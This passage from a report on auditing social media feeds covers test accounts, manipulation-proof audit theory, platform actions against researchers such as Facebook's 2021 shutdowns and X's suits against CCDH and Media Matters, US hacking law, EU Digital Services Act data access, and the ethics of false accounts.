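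Press investigations, not the inspections themselves, made both cases public, so the lack of a proven case for social media feeds is only weak evidence that none exists.

Some audit results count against the idea that platforms routinely show auditors a milder feed than other users get. In the 2026 test with fictional 13-year-old boys, TikTok recommended posts about suicide or self-harm to five of the six accounts. A platform that wanted to mislead auditors would presumably make its feed look safer, so the possibility of special treatment casts more doubt on reassuring findings than on alarming ones. For example, *The DSA's Blind Spot* found no sign that TikTok profiled minors for the ads it sells. Nothing suggests that TikTok recognised those accounts, but a result like this needs more checking than a screenshot of a harmful recommendation.

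### Audits that allow for changed answers

Computer scientists have studied what an audit can establish if the company may adjust its system in response. Yan and Zhang (2022), in *Active Fairness Auditing*, call an audit manipulation-proof if its estimate stays accurate for every system that is consistent with the answers the company has already given. Let V be the set of all those systems, and let μ(h) be what the auditor wants to know about a system h, such as the gap between two groups' approval rates. The uncertainty that remains after the audit is:

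largest μ(h) in V − smallest μ(h) in V

Suppose an auditor knows that a lender approves everyone above a certain income. If the lender rejects an applicant with $30,000 and approves one with $31,000, the cut-off lies between the two, and the auditor can predict almost every other decision. If the lender could be using any rule, the auditor would learn only those two decisions.

*Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (Godinot et al., 2024) proves that if a model is flexible enough to fit any data, no way of choosing questions does better than picking them at random. Large recommenders are probably closer to this case than to the lender with a cut-off. They also change constantly, so a platform may have a legitimate reason to give a different answer the next day. This theory covers systems that make yes-or-no decisions, not feeds that learn from each user, so feed auditors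 have to rely on practical checks.

An auditor can check for special treatment by comparing puppets with volunteers, much as Portland compared bookings with walk-up inspections. If both run the same search from the same city at the same time and only the puppets get unusually mild results, the platform may be treating the puppets differently, but the volunteers' longer histories could also explain the gap. New accounts that volunteers open and use by hand would be a closer comparison. If the platform recognised the volunteers too, the two groups' results could match and still be misleading.

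Auditors can request each account's records afterwards, and these can show which of the account's actions the platform registered. The records are less likely to reveal a hidden restriction, because the platform decides what they include.

### Tools that Facebook shut out in 2021

Platforms can also act openly against researchers they have identified. New York University's Ad Observatory gave volunteers a browser extension that shared the political ads Facebook showed them, so researchers did not have to rely on Facebook's own ad archive. In August 2021, Facebook disabled the researchers' accounts. It said it was protecting users' privacy, as a settlement with the Federal Trade Commission required. An official at the commission replied that the settlement did not stop Facebook from making exceptions for good-faith research. *Having your Privacy Cake and Eating it Too* (Imana, Korolova and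 Heidemann, 2022) lists the shutdown among several ways in which Facebook has limited transparency while citing privacy.

AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group in Berlin, ended a crowdsourced audit of Instagram in July 2021. About 1,500 volunteers had installed an extension that recorded posts in their feeds, and the group had reported that Instagram favoured pictures showing bare skin. Facebook, Instagram's owner, told the group that the project broke its terms of service and violated European data-protection law by collecting data about people who had not consented. AlgorithmWatch took this as a threat of legal action and stopped, though Facebook denied that it had threatened to sue. The data already collected were still sound, but nobody could later recover what the volunteers' feeds showed after the project ended.

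In *Technical methods for regulatory inspection of algorithmic systems* (December 2021), the Ada Lovelace Institute recommended giving online-safety regulators the power to penalise platforms that actively disrupt independent audits.

### X's lawsuits against its critics

In 2023, X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), the campaign group that later ran the test with fictional 13-year-olds. X claimed that CCDH's research had violated X's terms of service (Knight Institute, *Order (granting CCDH's Motion to Dismiss)*, 2024). Judge Charles Breyer dismissed the suit in March 2024, writing that X was "far more concerned about CCDH's speech than it is its data collection methods" (Fortune, 2024). X appealed the dismissal.

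X's case against Media Matters has gone further. In November 2023, the group published screenshots of ads for Apple, IBM and other companies beside pro-Nazi posts on X. Several large advertisers stopped advertising on the platform. Four days after the article, X sued Media Matters for business disparagement and interference with its contracts.

Much of the dispute is about what a single test account can show. X Corp. used its own records to reconstruct the account's behaviour. It alleges that the account followed only 30 others, all either fringe figures or large brands, whereas a typical active user follows 219. It also alleges that Media Matters kept scrolling and refreshing the page, so the account received 13 to 15 times as many ads per hour as a typical user.

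If these allegations are accurate, the screenshots are weak evidence of what most people see on X, but they are still evidence of what X's safeguards allow. X says the pairings made up about one in 110 million of the impressions it served that day, but that total includes impressions served to people who follow no extremists. X also says that only one account saw the ads from IBM, Comcast and Oracle beside the posts in the article, which leaves out other ads beside other extremist posts. A better test of the safeguards would count how often people who follow extremist accounts see any major company's ad beside an extremist post.

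X's complaint that Media Matters did not disclose its method is stronger. Readers need to know whom a test account followed, how long it ran and how many posts it was shown. X could work this out from its own records, which readers and advertisers could not see.

The Texas court refused to dismiss the suit in August 2024, according to Fortune (2024). A May 2025 court schedule on PacerMonitor set a jury trial for 23 February 2026. In July 2025, an appeals court told the judge to reconsider whether to move the case to California (Bloomberg Law, *X Corp. Will Again Face Media Matters’ Texas to California Bid*, 2025). In April 2026, the suit was still in the Texas court, with no verdict. That month the judge ordered Media Matters to hand over employee lists and information about its editorial process (Brewer, *Judge Orders Media Matters To Give X Its Employee Lists*, 2026).

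X is also suing Media Matters in Ireland and Singapore, and in December 2025 another US appeals court lifted an order that had blocked those suits. Media Matters said it had already spent millions of dollars on its defence, according to Bloomberg Law's *X Can Proceed With International Lawsuits Against Media Matters* (2025). Costs like these could deter a small research group from publishing an audit even if it expected to win in court.

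### US law on false accounts

The main US law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation or to exceed authorised access. Researchers long feared that opening a false account in breach of a website's terms might violate the Act. In 2016, Christian Sandvig, lead author of the 2014 paper that described the sock-puppet audit, and other researchers sued the government over this.

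By the time the resulting case, Sandvig v. Barr, ended in March 2020, it concerned two researchers who wanted to use fictitious profiles to test employment websites for discrimination. A federal trial court in Washington, D.C. held that breaking public websites' terms in this way does not violate the act's ban on unauthorised access. The planned research was not a crime under that reading, so the court dismissed the case as moot without deciding whether the Constitution protects such research. Other courts do not have to follow its interpretation of the act.

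The Supreme Court also read the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act narrowly in Van Buren v. United States (2021), which concerned a police officer who had looked up a number plate for money. It held that people exceed their authorised access when they enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them, but not when they misuse information they are entitled to see. It left open whether a company can put something off limits through its terms alone or needs a technical barrier, such as a password. In May 2022, the Department of Justice adopted a policy against bringing charges merely because someone had broken a website's terms, though a later administration could reverse it.

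Platforms can still ban an account or sue for breach of contract. The data company hiQ had won rulings that scraping public LinkedIn pages probably did not break the hacking law, but in November 2022 a federal court in California ruled that LinkedIn's user agreement prohibited both scraping and false accounts. A US auditor who only opens a false account therefore seems to face little risk of prosecution, but a greater risk of a civil suit.

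US researchers have also sought a legal right to platforms' data. The Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, a bill introduced in December 2022, would have covered platforms with at least 25 million monthly users. The National Science Foundation would have approved researchers and their projects. The bill lapsed, as did a version introduced in 2023.

### Access and audits under the Digital Services Act

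The EU's Digital Services Act puts its strictest duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Under Article 40, these companies must let eligible researchers, including some at non-profit organisations, use publicly accessible data to study risks to society.

Internal data are harder to get. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and show that they can keep the data secure. A national regulator decides on the application, though the platform can ask for changes if it doesn't have the data or if supplying them would endanger security or trade secrets. This procedure has been open since 29 October 2025, when the European Commission's detailed rules took effect. In principle, researchers could use it to answer questions that they can't answer with test accounts, such as how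 many 13-year-olds were shown a certain kind of video.

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act does not give researchers a right to open false accounts, but the European Commission has objected to blanket bans on collecting public data. In December 2025, it fined X €120 million for several breaches of the act. One breach was X's failure to give researchers adequate access to public data, partly because its terms prohibited even eligible researchers from scraping.

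Article 37 requires the same large companies to pay an independent organisation to audit their compliance at least once a year. The companies must give these auditors access to data and premises, and must not hamper or unduly influence their work. This is close to the protection the Ada Lovelace Institute recommended, but it covers auditors the company hires, not outside researchers with test accounts.

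Meßmer and Degeling (2023) warned in *Auditing Recommender Systems* that without clear procedures, such audits could become "audit-washing", with platforms using them to legitimise what they already do. They proposed that auditors start with a specific scenario, such as a young adult in a personal crisis whose timeline contains too much self-harm content, and then choose tests to fit it. The Commission has since issued rules on how the auditors must work, but platforms still choose and pay them.

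Imana and colleagues propose a way for outsiders to test a ranking system without seeing its code or its users' data. Platforms use relevance estimators, algorithms that score how relevant a post or ad is to each user. An auditor would submit an ad and a list of people whose gender, for example, the auditor already knows. The platform would score the ad for each person, add random noise to protect their data, and return the scores. The auditor could then compare the scores for men and women. For job ads, Imana and colleagues calculate that an audit would typically need about four times as many people because of the noise, and at most 6.34 times as many.

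If the platform returned its algorithm's scores, an auditor could separate the algorithm's preferences from differences in how people use the platform, which outside audits struggle to do. But the auditor would have to trust that these were the scores the platform used. Recording the ads that volunteers see would provide a partial check.

### False accounts and other people's posts

An audit can be legal and still be unethical. A researcher who uses a false account deceives the platform, but asking permission first could change the behaviour under study. Public inspectors use the same kind of deception, as Portland's officers did when they posed as passengers. Researchers usually justify it by arguing that the question matters and is hard to answer any other way, as social scientists did when they deceived landlords.

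The effect on other users matters too, which is one reason some test accounts never like, follow or post. An audit can also involve people without contacting them. Imana and colleagues point out that some advertising audits build their target audiences from public records, such as voter data, and so include people in an experiment without their knowledge.

People whose posts appear in a volunteer's feed are in a similar position. The 463 people whose Twitter accounts Bouchaud and colleagues analysed followed about 182,000 accounts between them, almost 400 for every volunteer. Asking all these account holders for consent would be impractical, and removing everyone who did not reply would leave little of the feed to study. European data-protection law does not require researchers to inform each person if that would take disproportionate effort, but they must protect the data and collect no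 more than they need.

How much protection a post needs depends on who wrote it and for whom. A member of parliament who posts on X is addressing the public, and a study of political exposure may have to name them. A Facebook post written for a few friends needs more protection, and a researcher who only wants to count political posts may not need the text. Quoting even a public post can identify its author, because anyone can search for the words.

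AlgorithmWatch said that as soon as data reached its server, it deleted any about people who had not agreed to take part, and that anyone could check this in its published code. An extension that labels posts on the volunteer's own computer and sends only the totals would protect those people better, because their posts would never reach the researchers. But researchers who later found a mistake in the labelling could not go back to the posts to correct it.
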